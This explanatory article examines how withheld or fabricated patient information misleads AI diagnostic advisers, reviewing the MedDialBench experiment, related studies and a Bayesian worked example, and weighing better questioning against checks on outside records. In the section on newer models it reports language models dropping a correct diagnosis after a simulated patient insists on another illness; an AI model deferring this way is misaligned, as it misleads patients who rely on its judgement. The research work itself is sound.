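# Better questioning and independent verification as defences against misleading inputs in AI decision support

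## What are misleading inputs, and what are the two defences against them?

AI decision support means an AI system that gathers or receives information about a case, such as a patient, a loan application or a broken machine, and recommends a judgement or an action. The system is often a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, which can hold a conversation and then write a recommendation. Most research on how misleading inputs affect such systems comes from medicine. An American statute quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy describes one medical kind as software meant for "supporting or providing recommendations to a health care professional". AI decision support also includes software that advises patients directly.

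A language model starts with general knowledge but no facts about the particular case. It has to get those facts from a source, meaning a person, a document or a tool. For example, a user may describe the problem, someone may attach a referral letter, or the model may call a tool such as a search engine or a hospital's records system. A language model that takes several steps by itself in this way is called an agent.

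OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT now draws on all of these. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users in the United States can connect their medical records and Apple Health, Apple's store of health data, so that ChatGPT can use them when answering questions. Broderick (2026), in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*, reported a similar link for healthcare organisations. But many conversations still depend on what the patient chooses to type, and Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, reports a hospital physician's warning that the answers go wrong when patients leave out context.

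### Missing information and false information

Suppose a woman asks an AI adviser what to take for a headache. Everything she says is true, but she does not mention that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The adviser suggests ibuprofen, which is reasonable for most people with a headache but risky for her, because the two drugs together make serious bleeding more likely.

Now suppose she does mention the warfarin, but also reports a fever and a stiff neck that she never had. Together with a headache, those symptoms suggest meningitis, so the adviser sends her to an emergency department. This time the adviser has every relevant fact, but two of the symptoms she reported are false.

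Inputs can mislead a system by leaving out true and relevant facts, or by presenting untrue or distorted statements as fact. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) calls these "information deficit" and "information pollution". Researchers reproduce both with simulated patients, usually a second language model working from a script. The simulated patient hides true facts in the withholding condition and invents or distorts symptoms in the fabricating condition.

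The line between false and missing information is less clear than the headache example suggests. If the adviser asks the woman whether she takes any medicines and she falsely says no, the only effect of her answer is to withhold a true fact. Luo and colleagues classified denial as false information when they designed their experiment, but concluded from the results that it behaves more like missing information. Whether a statement leaves the adviser with a missing fact or a wrong one seems to matter more than whether the statement is true.

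### Misleading without lying

People can give either kind of input without lying. Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, collected 692 English and Chinese medical dialogues, some real and some role-played, in which a patient said something that a careful doctor would need to clarify, check or negotiate. One patient described a blood sugar level of eight hundred, which would normally be an emergency, as under control. A parent mentioned adding millet porridge to a baby's diet and then said the family had added no new foods. Another patient asked about meningitis because it came up first on Google.

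Of the 692 dialogues, 275 contained proposed self-diagnoses of this last sort, 91 contained contradictions and 65 contained plain factual errors. In the other 261, the patient resisted the recommended care. Li and colleagues picked the dialogues because they contained such behaviour, so the counts show how common each type was within this set, not how often patients behave this way in general. They regard the behaviour as normal variation in health literacy, expectations, emotion and ways of talking.

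Memory is suggestible too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Many Explanations for Why Patients Overreport Their Symptoms* describes an experiment in which students rated their own symptoms on a five-point scale. The researchers then secretly raised two of each student's answers by two points and interviewed the students about them. About 63% did not notice, and a week later they rated the altered symptoms higher than the others. In another study, people with mild brain injuries reported more symptoms when they completed a long checklist than when they recalled symptoms unaided. This is a problem for any defence that relies on asking more questions, because the wording of a question can itself introduce false information into the answer.

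Some people also misread their own bodies. In a summary of their work for the Society of Clinical Psychology, psychologists Harald Merckelbach and Brechje Dandachi-FitzGerald point to alexithymia, or difficulty working out what one feels. Someone with this trait may mistake ordinary tiredness or muscle pain for a sign of disease. Among 40 psychiatric outpatients with no obvious motive to exaggerate, they found a moderate correlation (0.56) between alexithymia and over-reporting.

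### How often patients withhold or exaggerate

To show that their scripts resemble real behaviour, Luo and colleagues say that 60–81% of patients report having withheld relevant information from clinicians, and that exaggeration or fabrication occurs in 15–50% of clinical assessments, depending on the setting. These two rates measure different things.

The rate for withholding comes from *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018). In two online surveys, Levy and colleagues asked 4,510 American adults whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. In the sample with an average age of 36, 81.1% said yes, as did 61.4% in the sample of people aged 50 and over.

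"Ever" covers a lifetime of appointments, so these figures do not mean that patients withhold information in most consultations. Not every hidden item would mislead a diagnosis, either. Patients most often hid that they disagreed with the clinician's recommendation (45.7% of the younger sample and 31.4% of the older), and next most often that they had not understood the instructions. Like the woman on warfarin, 15.5% and 10.4% respectively had deliberately left out a medicine. The true rates may be higher because, as Levy and colleagues point out, people who hide things from doctors may also hide them from surveys. The researchers asked only about human clinicians, and people may be more or less open with software.

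Respondents mostly withheld information because they did not want to be judged or lectured, a reason they gave for 81.8% of the omissions in the younger sample and 64.1% in the older. For roughly a third of the omissions in each sample, they also ticked that they had not thought the information mattered. A system ought to be able to get that information easily by asking for it.

For exaggeration, Luo and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Merckelbach, Dandachi-FitzGerald and others, whose main argument is that patients over-report for many reasons besides malingering (faking or exaggerating on purpose for outside gain). Separate figures from different settings vary at least as widely as 15–50%. The lowest are specialists' estimates in *Base rates of malingering and symptom exaggeration* (2002), a survey of American neuropsychologists that covered 33,531 cases a year. *Prevalence of Symptom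 Overreporting in the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from a 75-item questionnaire of unlikely symptoms, given to patients outside any legal dispute. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* (Darzi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed assessments that an insurer or employer had ordered, where the person examined stood to gain from a worse result.

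| Source | Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base rates of malingering and symptom exaggeration* | Medical cases | Probable malingering, by specialists' estimate | 8% |
| *Base rates of malingering and symptom exaggeration* | Injury and disability cases | Probable malingering, by specialists' estimate | 29–30% |
| Puente-López and colleagues | Clinical patients, no legal dispute | More than 16 unlikely symptoms endorsed | 36% |
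| Darzi and colleagues | Assessments for insurers or employers | Exaggeration, by tests plus clinical findings | 35% (17–67% across studies) |

The 8% and the 36% both describe more or less ordinary patients, and the gap between them comes mostly from what each method picks up. A high questionnaire score does not prove that a patient lied, and Puente-López and colleagues say that telling true alarms from false ones remains unsolved.

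Darzi and colleagues rate their own evidence as low-certainty because nobody has formally validated the criteria for exaggeration. Clarke, Craig and colleagues (2025) make stronger criticisms in *The stigmatization of patients with chronic pain due to assessed exaggeration*. They note that all eleven chronic-pain studies in Darzi's review came from one group of researchers, who used criteria they had devised themselves and drew largely on the records of a single psychology practice, so the same patients may appear several times. They also object to reading exaggeration as deceit, because people in chronic pain may stress their suffering to be believed, and someone who exaggerates can still be disabled.

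The 60–81% and 15–50% figures don't show how much more common withholding is than giving false information, because the first is a lifetime rate and the second is a rate per assessment. The nearest lifetime figure for false information comes from *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain*, in which about a third of participants admitted to having feigned symptoms at some point. Most of the counts behind the 15–50% range concern brain injury, chronic pain or psychiatric illness, often with money at stake, and they combine exaggerated complaints with invented ones. For someone asking a chatbot about a headache, the low end of that range is probably the better guess for deliberate invention, and honest errors would add to it.

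### The two defences

One defence is a better inquiry strategy, which is how a system chooses its questions, their order and when to stop asking. A system that stops as soon as it has a plausible explanation for the headache may never ask about medicines. One that always asks about medicines, allergies, past illnesses and family history makes the conversation longer but gives the woman a chance to mention the warfarin, though she may still not mention it.

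The other defence, architectural verification, is a check built into the system around the model. It compares what the model was told with other data before the advice or action goes out. Suppose the woman denies taking any medicines. Before the ibuprofen recommendation reaches her, the software looks up her electronic health record (the stored file of a patient's notes, test results, diagnoses and medicines), finds that a pharmacy dispensed warfarin last month, and holds the recommendation back. The software runs this check every time, even if nothing in the conversation looked suspicious. Instructing the model to be sceptical of patients would not count as architectural verification, because it adds no data.

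The stiff neck began yesterday and is unlikely to be in the file, so a records search may be no use and somebody has to examine her neck.

Verification depends heavily on whether the other data are independent, meaning that their errors do not come from the same source as those in the statement being checked. A blood test is independent of the patient's account because the laboratory measures the blood directly. A line in last year's clinic notes reading "no regular medicines" is not independent if the doctor wrote it down from the patient's own answer. A single health record usually holds both sorts of data. Asking a second language model to reread the conversation does not provide an independent check, because both models work from the same words.

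Independence also depends on the statement being checked. A pharmacy's log is good evidence of whether the woman collected her warfarin but poor evidence of whether she swallowed it. In the survey by Levy and colleagues, 22.5% of the younger respondents and 17.6% of the older ones had at some time hidden from a clinician that they were not taking a medicine as instructed.

### The claim

In April 2026 Luo and colleagues matched each defence to one kind of misleading input. Better questioning can recover missing information, but false information needs to be checked against outside data, such as physical examination findings, laboratory results or electronic health records.

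They based this on simulated consultations in which language models played both doctor and patient. Doctors already knew that patients leave things out and get things wrong; an old saying in medicine is to double the drinking a patient admits to and halve the exercise. Luo and colleagues added the division of labour, which gives designers some guidance on where better questions will stop helping. Their claim is about diagnosis. Insurers and help desks also receive both kinds of misleading input, but applying the claim to them is an inference.

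The claim has several parts, which could stand or fall separately:

- Questioning recovers missing information. Hardly anyone would deny that it recovers some. The open matter is how much, and how many extra questions it takes.
- Questioning does not repair false information. This is the boldest part. It would fail if good questions led people to contradict themselves, or brought out enough true facts to outweigh the false ones.
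- Outside data do repair it. That requires the data to exist, to be correct and to bear on the false statement, and it requires the system to act on a mismatch when it finds one.
- A system can tell which defence it needs. Luo and colleagues knew which patients were withholding and which were fabricating, because they had written the instructions. An adviser in the middle of a real consultation has only the conversation to go on.

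## What did the founding experiment find, and what did it leave untested?

Luo and colleagues built *MedDialBench* to measure how much a patient's difficult behaviour can distort a diagnosis, and which kind of behaviour distorts it most. Five language models played the doctor: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model worked through 85 cases, and each case had 17 versions that differed only in how the patient behaved, for a total of 7,225 dialogues.

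### How the experiment worked

The cases came from *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier simulated clinic in which a doctor model could talk to the patient and ask a separate "measurement agent" for examination findings and test results, such as blood pressure or an X-ray. Luo and colleagues kept the conversation but removed the examinations and tests. The doctor model questioned the patient in the inquiry phase and named the illness in the diagnosis phase, using its own words rather than choosing from a list.

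The researchers varied five dimensions of the patient's behaviour, each at a milder and a more severe level, producing ten versions of a case with a single difficult behaviour. Six more versions combined two severe behaviours, and in the last the patient cooperated fully. The table shows how much each single behaviour changed accuracy (the share of correct diagnoses) compared with the cooperative version. The figures are averages across the five models, calculated from the accuracies Luo and colleagues published for each.

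| Dimension | Milder level | Change in accuracy (points) | Severe level | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic consistency | Occasional contradiction | −3.1 | Fabricating | −22.4 |
| Health cognition | Partial understanding | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
| Disclosure | Reluctant | −2.8 | Withholding | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatient | −6.6 | Dominant | −8.2 |
| Expression style | Vague | +0.7 | Incoherent | +2.4 |

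Luo and colleagues meant both withholding and a dominant attitude to represent missing information. Denial did about as much harm as withholding, which is partly why they came to see the two as alike. Incoherence did no harm on average. Incoherent patients still gave the facts, but less clearly.

In each case, the patient followed a script that set out what to hide or distort. The patient in case 079 was a 59-year-old man who had had an attack of dizziness. Under the withholding script, he hid 9 of the 15 facts that mattered and would reveal each one only after the doctor asked about it directly, explained why it was relevant and reassured him. Under the fabricating script, he contradicted himself. He denied vomiting and later admitted it, and he said the attack had lasted 10 to 15 minutes before agreeing that it had lasted about three.

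Most of the language models tested played such a patient poorly. In a pilot, Luo and colleagues had four models play a patient with every behaviour at its most extreme, and checked for nine things the patient ought to do, such as hiding night sweats at first. Claude Opus 4.5 did all nine, Qwen3-Max six, Gemini 3 Pro five and GPT-5.1 two. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore played the patient in all 7,225 dialogues. In a later check of 100 of them, it fully carried out the assigned behaviour in 94% of the dialogues with a difficult patient, and never added a behaviour that was not in the script.

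Another model, Qwen3-Max, judged whether each diagnosis was right. If a diagnosis was wrong because of what the patient hid or made up, it labelled the doctor "misled". To test these judgements, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro mark 220 of the same dialogues and measured the two models' agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on whether the diagnosis was right was high (κ = 0.882).

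### What false and missing information cost

| Model | Cooperative patient | Withholding | Fabricating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 90.6% | 76.5% (−14.1) | 60.0% (−30.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 74.1% (−8.3) | 63.5% (−18.9) |
| Claude | 77.6% | 68.2% (−9.4) | 55.3% (−22.3) |
| DeepSeek | 74.1% | 62.4% (−11.7) | 54.1% (−20.0) |
| Qwen | 69.4% | 63.5% (−5.9) | 49.4% (−20.0) |
| Average | 78.8% | 68.9% (−9.9) | 56.5% (−22.4) |

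Every model lost more accuracy when patients fabricated information than when they withheld it, from 1.7 times as much (DeepSeek) to 3.4 times (Qwen). Fabricating was also the only single behaviour with a statistically significant effect in all five models, while withholding had a significant effect only in DeepSeek and Gemini. These results come from McNemar's test, which uses the cases a model got right with one patient and wrong with the other.

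Being good at diagnosis gave little protection. Gemini did best with cooperative patients, lost the most when they fabricated, and ended up behind GPT-5.4.

Withholding and fabricating had similar effects on information coverage, the share of a case's relevant facts that came out during the dialogue, but very different effects on accuracy. Withholding lowered coverage by about eight percentage points and accuracy by 9.9 points. Fabricating lowered coverage by only six points but accuracy by 22.4 points. The doctor models obtained nearly as many true facts from a fabricating patient as from an honest one, yet got far more cases wrong. The false statements caused these extra errors, and collecting more true facts could have closed only the small gap in coverage. The next section discusses why false statements do so much harm even when the true facts are available.

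The coverage figures also support the more modest half of the claim, that questioning recovers missing information. In case 079, the script hid 9 of the 15 facts, so a doctor who uncovered none of them would have ended with 40% coverage. If the other scripts hid a similar share, an average fall of eight points means the doctor models uncovered most of the hidden facts.

It is unclear how far to trust the smaller differences, because each model was tested only once on each version of a case. Claude scored 84.7% with vague patients against 77.6% with cooperative ones, and Qwen scored 76.5% with incoherent patients against 69.4% with cooperative ones. Each gain amounts to six more correct diagnoses out of 85 cases. It is hard to see why a vaguer patient would be easier to diagnose, so differences of about six cases may well be chance. The models each got 16 to 26 fewer cases right when patients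 fabricated information, which is a much larger difference, and 5 to 12 fewer when patients withheld information.

The two behaviours also can't be compared on a common scale. Nobody can say how many invented symptoms equal nine hidden facts, and a script that hid all 15 would presumably have been worse than any fabrication. The difference nearly disappears at the milder levels, where occasional contradiction caused a drop of 3.1 points and reluctance a drop of 2.8. The headline comparison therefore shows that these fabricating scripts did more harm than these withholding scripts, but not that false information is two or three times as harmful as missing information. The coverage result is less affected by this problem, because the fabricating patients caused errors without withholding many facts, whatever the dose.

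### When a patient hides some facts and invents others

A patient who hides some facts may well invent others, so Luo and colleagues also tested pairs of behaviours to see whether two together do more harm than their separate effects would predict. They measured this with the observed-to-expected ratio, which is based on Bliss independence, an idea from drug research. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives the example of two drugs that each reduce a tumour's growth to 40% of normal. If the drugs work independently, together they should reduce growth to 40% of 40%, or 16%. Growth below 16% would mean that the drugs strengthen each other.

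The same reasoning applies to diagnoses. GPT-5.4 diagnosed 82.4% of cases correctly with cooperative patients, 74.1% with withholding patients and 63.5% with fabricating patients. Withholding therefore left it with about 90% of its original accuracy, and fabrication with about 77%. If the two behaviours act independently, its accuracy with patients who do both should be 77% of 90% of 82.4%, or 57.1%, but it was 47.1%.

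Observed-to-expected ratio = 47.1 × 82.4 / (63.5 × 74.1) = 0.82

A ratio of 1 means that the behaviours add up in this sense, and a ratio below 1 means that they make each other worse. Across the five models, the average ratio was 0.81 for fabricating with withholding, 0.78 for fabricating with denial and 0.70 for fabricating with incoherence. The ratios for the three pairs without fabricating were between 0.97 and 1.09. When fabricating was combined with another behaviour, models failed 35–44% of the cases they had solved under each behaviour alone.

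Luo and colleagues describe the ratios for pairs that include fabricating as consistently below 1. The average for fabricating with withholding is below 1, but the published accuracies give 0.60 for Claude and 1.04 for Gemini, which did no worse with the combination than expected from its two separate losses. Some of the newly failed cases must also come from ordinary variation between runs.

Such an interaction would still matter for the two defences. If a false story does more harm when true facts are missing, then better questioning should also give some protection against false information, by drawing out those facts.

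### Three cases

The patient in Case 049 had haemophilia, an inherited disorder in which blood does not clot properly. The patient had been bleeding after a tooth extraction, and hid a personal and family history of bruising and swollen joints. The doctor models diagnosed bleeding caused by the extraction. That diagnosis was sensible given the information they had, so better reasoning would not have corrected it. They needed to ask whether the patient bruised easily or had relatives who did.

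The man in case 079 had benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (BPPV), a harmless inner-ear problem that causes short spells of spinning when the head changes position. All five models diagnosed it when he cooperated, when he only withheld information, and when he only fabricated it. When he did both, four models diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that often warns of a stroke. He had exaggerated how long the attack lasted and hinted at slurred speech and blurred vision. He also no longer volunteered that it was over in three minutes and began when he moved his head, which would have corrected the false impression.

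Qwen got the diagnosis right. It asked the patient whether the episode had started immediately after he moved his head, for example by rolling over in bed, and he said it had. Qwen then put him through the Dix-Hallpike manoeuvre, in which a doctor tips the patient back quickly with the head turned to see whether the vertigo returns, and it did. The experiment supplied no examination findings, so the model playing the patient must have produced that result, and what looked like a physical examination was another answer from the same source.

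In case 084 the patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigid muscles and confusion. The patient combined denial with fabrication, inventing a pounding headache, a sore neck and diarrhoea. Headache, sore neck and fever together suggest meningitis, which four of the five models diagnosed. Claude asked about medicines, learned that the patient was taking the antipsychotic haloperidol, and made the correct diagnosis. GPT-5.4 and Gemini never asked about medicines.

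### Does the experiment show that questioning cannot repair false information?

Luo and colleagues noticed that some models questioned patients exhaustively while others were more efficient, and they based their conclusion about questioning on that comparison. They did not tell any model to ask more, ask less or ask in a different order. But GPT-5.4 and Claude differ in much more than how many questions they ask, including what they know about medicine. Gemini also ran with its "thinking" mode on, as it required, while the others ran in their standard mode.

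The published accuracies do not fit the conclusion. If it were right, the exhaustive questioners should do clearly better with patients who withhold information and no better with those who fabricate it.

| Questioning style | Average loss under withholding (points) | Average loss under fabricating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek) | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Efficient (Claude, Gemini) | 11.8 | 26.5 |
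| Difference | 1.8 | 7.0 |

The exhaustive questioners had a small advantage when information was withheld and a larger one when it was fabricated, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. This comparison is calculated from the paper's table of results, and Luo and colleagues do not present it.

Part of the 7-point difference comes from Gemini, which started with the highest accuracy and so had the most to lose. Measuring each loss as a share of the model's starting accuracy shrinks the difference but does not reverse it. Under withholding, the exhaustive pair kept 87% of their original accuracy and the efficient pair kept 86%. Under fabricating, the exhaustive pair kept 75% and the efficient pair kept 69%. The prediction also fails without Gemini, because Claude lost 9.4 points under withholding, slightly less than the exhaustive pair.

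The accuracies do not show the claimed asymmetry, so the case for it needs other evidence. They also do not establish that exhaustive questioning works against false information, because the comparison is only two models against two, and 1.8 points is about one and a half cases out of 85. Qwen, the fifth model, lost the least accuracy of all under withholding.

Luo and colleagues rely mainly on the "misled" label. They report that, under false information, the judge labelled 22–32% of dialogues as misled, regardless of how many turns the doctor model took. This label is much less reliable than the verdict on the diagnosis, with agreement between the two judges at only κ = 0.469. A common set of guidelines calls values from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, but *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that the statisticians who proposed those bands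 said they were arbitrary.

The way the researchers chose the judge does not settle whether its "misled" labels are reliable. They rewrote its instructions seven times and compared three candidate models' labels with human labels on 15 dialogues. Qwen3-Max agreed with every human "misled" label, Gemini 3 Pro with 80% and GPT-5.1 with 20%. The sample is small, and the wide spread suggests that the label is hard to apply. In case 084, for example, GPT-5.4 received a false report of a sore neck and also failed to ask about medicines. Either could count as the cause of its error. Luo and colleagues treat the label as exploratory for this reason.

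Cases 079 and 084 count against the strong version of the claim. In both, one well-aimed question brought out a true fact that outweighed the false story, without any outside data. All five models also caught the man's contradictions in case 079 when he did nothing but fabricate. In case 084, the choice of question separated success from failure, since Claude was one of the efficient questioners and GPT-5.4 one of the exhaustive ones. Asking many questions is only one part of an inquiry strategy. Luo and colleagues discuss case 084 and say that inquiry strategy deserves systematic study.

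The scripts raise a further doubt because they gave questioning a way to succeed with some patients but perhaps not others. A withholding patient would reveal a hidden fact once the doctor asked directly, gave a reason and offered reassurance. Among the fabricating patients, the man in case 079 would eventually admit to vomiting, and Luo and colleagues designed his contradictions so that persistent questions could resolve each of them. The patient in case 084 made up symptoms during the conversation, and the script, as Luo and colleagues describe it, never had the patient take them back. Both patients count as fabricating in the experiment, so its averages cannot show whether questioning fails against contradictions, invented symptoms or both. Real patients may also hold on to a secret more stubbornly than the withholding patients did.

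A direct test would give a single model different questioning strategies and try each one on patients who withhold information and patients who fabricate it. Varying the questioning is not difficult. Schmidgall and colleagues changed how many exchanges GPT-4 could have in their simulated clinic, counting both questions to the patient and requests for measurements. Cutting the limit from 20 to 10 lowered its accuracy from 52% to 25%, while raising it to 30 made the result slightly worse. The experiment shows how much questioning can affect one model's accuracy, but it is not a direct test because it did not compare patients who withhold with patients who fabricate.

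### The recommended remedy was not part of the test

Luo and colleagues recommend checking what patients say against outside data, but the doctor models in their experiment had none. They infer that such data should help because conversation alone seemed to fail. The inference is reasonable, since a blood test can contradict a patient, but the experiment gives no estimate of how many errors such checks would prevent, or how often they would overrule a patient who was telling the truth.

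The cases would have allowed such a test, because in *AgentClinic* they included examination findings for the measurement agent to give out. Rerunning the fabricating scripts with that agent switched back on would have tested the remedy on the errors it is meant to fix. Other researchers have since tested checks of this kind, and a later section covers their results.

### Small numbers and a single simulated patient

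Luo and colleagues accept that 85 cases is a small number. But they say that each case ran in 17 versions, that a power analysis done afterwards gave power above 0.86 for all five models, and that the main findings appeared in all five.

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It is useful for deciding how many cases to include, but power calculated from the results, called observed power, adds nothing to the significance test. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* illustrates this with a p-value of exactly 0.05, the usual threshold, which always corresponds to an observed power of 50%. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* likewise treats observed power as the p-value in another form. If Luo and colleagues used the accuracy drops they had observed, as calculations done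 afterwards usually do, their power figure only repeats that the effect was significant.

The argument from five models is stronger, because different companies trained them and fabrication badly hurt the performance of all five. But all five faced the same 85 cases and the same simulated patient, so a flaw in the scripts would affect every result. Neither reply resolves the concern about questioning style, where the relevant sample size is four models, not 85 cases.

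Luo and colleagues note as a limitation that one model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the patient throughout. This kept differences between patients from causing differences between the doctors, but the results may depend on how that model lies and hides information.

Other work suggests that the choice of patient model matters little when patients are cooperative. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the doctor and tested three models as the patient. Across 100 cases, accuracy stayed between 29% and 31%. In *AgentClinic*, the range was slightly wider, from 46% to 52%.

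Patients who fabricate are probably different. When Luo and colleagues tried smaller and cheaper models as patients, the two best scored only 0.15–0.35 out of 1 on following the incoherent and fabricating scripts, against about 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. A less skilful liar might well have done less damage, and a simulation cannot show how skilfully real patients lie.

The researchers also list some smaller limits. Each patient's behaviour stayed fixed throughout the dialogue, so none grew more trusting or more defensive. The scoring gave no partial credit, so a close diagnosis scored the same as one that was far off. The incoherent patients were unclear but said as much as the others, so the finding that incoherence did no harm may not hold for patients who are both unclear and brief.

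### Newer models

The models in the experiment are no longer the strongest available. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) compared GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Fable 5.2 on professional tasks such as chip design and legal work, but not on clinical medicine. Nobody appears to have rerun *MedDialBench* on these models, so its percentages describe the systems of early 2026.

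Related experiments give some idea of how later models behave. *The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions that the public is most likely to use. Each model gave a diagnosis based on a description of the symptoms. A simulated patient then insisted for three turns that they had a different illness, without reporting any new symptoms.

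When the patient suggested a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, the nine models adopted it as their leading diagnosis 32.1% of the time on average. Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of conversations and Luna in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have a disease that does not exist, Sonnet 5 never accepted the claim and Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, while the older Gemma-3-27B accepted it half the time. Luna still changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, more often to a third illness than to the one the patient had proposed.

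These patients reported real symptoms but had wrong opinions about them. A wrong opinion ought to be easier to resist than an invented symptom, because the model already has the facts it needs to reject the opinion. The results suggest that some newer models resist a patient's mistaken opinion fairly well, but they are little evidence of whether a made-up stiff neck would mislead those models less than it misled GPT-5.4.

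*DynamicDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to both the problem and the proposed remedy. Five newer models saw short videos of patients in 71 neurological cases, asked yes-or-no questions about each patient's history, ordered tests and then gave a diagnosis. In one part of the study, the researchers reversed a share of the history answers, changing yes to no and no or "unknown" to yes, but left the test results unchanged. The models could not ask follow-up questions, so they could not correct the altered answers through further questioning.

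Reversing 80% of the answers, a far higher rate of false answers than any ordinary patient would give, lowered accuracy in all five models. It fell by 18.3 points for Gemma-4-31B and 14.1 points for MiniMax-M3. GPT-5.6 Luna responded by ordering more tests, 13.2 per case instead of 8.5. It obtained about the same share of the decisive results as before, but its accuracy still fell.

One case shows how this can happen at a lower rate of false answers. A man of 34 had shaking hands because of Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, an inherited nerve disorder. When the researchers changed 7 of his 18 answers, the history suggested a sudden problem in the brain. This led the model to order stroke imaging and heart monitoring instead of the nerve conduction study, whose result was in the chart and had pointed to the right diagnosis when the answers were true. The model chose its own tests here, whereas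 architectural verification is supposed to avoid this problem by running its check whichever diagnosis the model is considering.

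## Why would a false answer be harder to repair than a missing one?

In the original experiment, patients who fabricated information caused far more errors than the few facts they withheld could explain. Luo and colleagues attribute this to "reasoning corruption", meaning that false inputs mislead the diagnosis directly. The term doesn't explain why an adviser can't correct the error by reasoning. Part of the explanation is logical and would apply to any adviser, human or machine. The rest concerns how language models treat a statement they can use.

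### Two patients, one conversation

The man in case 079 had harmless vertigo but hinted at a transient ischaemic attack, and he told the truth after one well-chosen question from Qwen.

Suppose instead that he answered every question exactly as an honest patient with a transient ischaemic attack would. The adviser chooses each question based on the answers it has already received, so it would ask both men the same questions and end up with two identical transcripts. Better questions would change what the transcripts contained, but they would still be identical to each other.

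Real patients with the same illness do not all answer alike, so the liar only has to give each possible answer as often as honest patients with the other illness give it. The strength of evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Every transcript is equally probable from the liar and from the honest patient, so the ratio is always 1. The adviser therefore finishes the conversation with the same odds that the patient is lying rather than honest as it had at the start.

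A doctor can tell them apart by tipping the man back and watching for the flickering eye movements that go with positional vertigo, which he cannot easily fake or suppress.

A patient can also give a false answer sincerely. One who mistakes muscle pain for a stiff neck will report a stiff neck every time the adviser asks. But he will probably answer the other questions truthfully, and some of those answers will fit badly with meningitis. The argument applies in full only when all of a patient's false answers fit one story.

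### A worked example

In an example with illustrative figures, an illness affects 10% of the patients who come in with a certain complaint. Honest patients report each of its symptoms with probability 0.8 if they have the illness and 0.1 if they do not. The example assumes that, among patients with the same diagnosis, having one symptom does not make another more likely.

A patient says yes to two symptoms. If the adviser takes the answers at face value, each yes is eight times as likely from a patient who has the illness as from one who doesn't, so the two together have a likelihood ratio of 8 × 8 = 64. They raise the odds of illness from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of 88%.

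Now suppose that 20% of patients fabricate, whether or not they are ill, and always say yes. The table follows 1,000 patients.

| Patients who say yes twice | Ill (100 patients) | Not ill (900 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 51 of 80 | 7 of 720 |
| Fabricating | 20 of 20 | 180 of 180 |
| Total | 71 | 187 |

Of the 258 patients who say yes twice, only 71 are ill, or 28%. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 64 to 3.4:

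(0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2) = 0.712 / 0.208 = 3.4

The 0.8 at the start of each bracket is the share of patients who are honest, and the 0.2 is the share who fabricate. The fabricators reduce the confidence the adviser can place in honest patients' answers. The 51 patients who are ill and told the truth gave answers that would have justified 88% confidence, but the adviser cannot tell them apart from the 180 healthy fabricators.

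An adviser might try to settle the matter by asking about more symptoms.

| Yes answers in a row | Probability of illness, taken at face value | Likelihood ratio, allowing for fabrication | Probability of illness, allowing for fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 3.4 | 28% |
| 3 | 98% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 2.3 | 20% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.4 | 14% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 1.05 | 10% |

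After the second yes, every further yes makes the illness less likely. Few ill patients have every symptom, so only about 11% of the honest ones would say yes ten times in a row, whereas every fabricator would. Of the patients who say yes all ten times, 96% are fabricators, whose answers carry no information about the illness. An adviser that ignores fabrication raises its estimate of the illness with each yes, even though the evidence for it is getting weaker.

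Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. They used experimental data in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent one 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups were so biased that 90% of witnesses would choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaked at three unanimous witnesses, and no number of unanimous witnesses could raise it to 95%. They point out that ancient Jewish law similarly freed a defendant if all 23 judges of the court voted to condemn.

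A question about an absurd symptom would expose someone who says yes to everything. A more skilled liar would say yes only as often as a real patient does. The likelihood ratio would then stop falling, but it could never exceed 5, whatever the adviser asked, because a fifth of healthy patients would be giving the same answers as ill ones. A ratio of 5 raises a 10% probability to only 36%. If these liars made up 1% of patients, the limit would be 100, enough to raise 10% to 92%. The argument is therefore much weaker where skilled, consistent fabrication is rare, as it probably is among people asking a chatbot about a headache.

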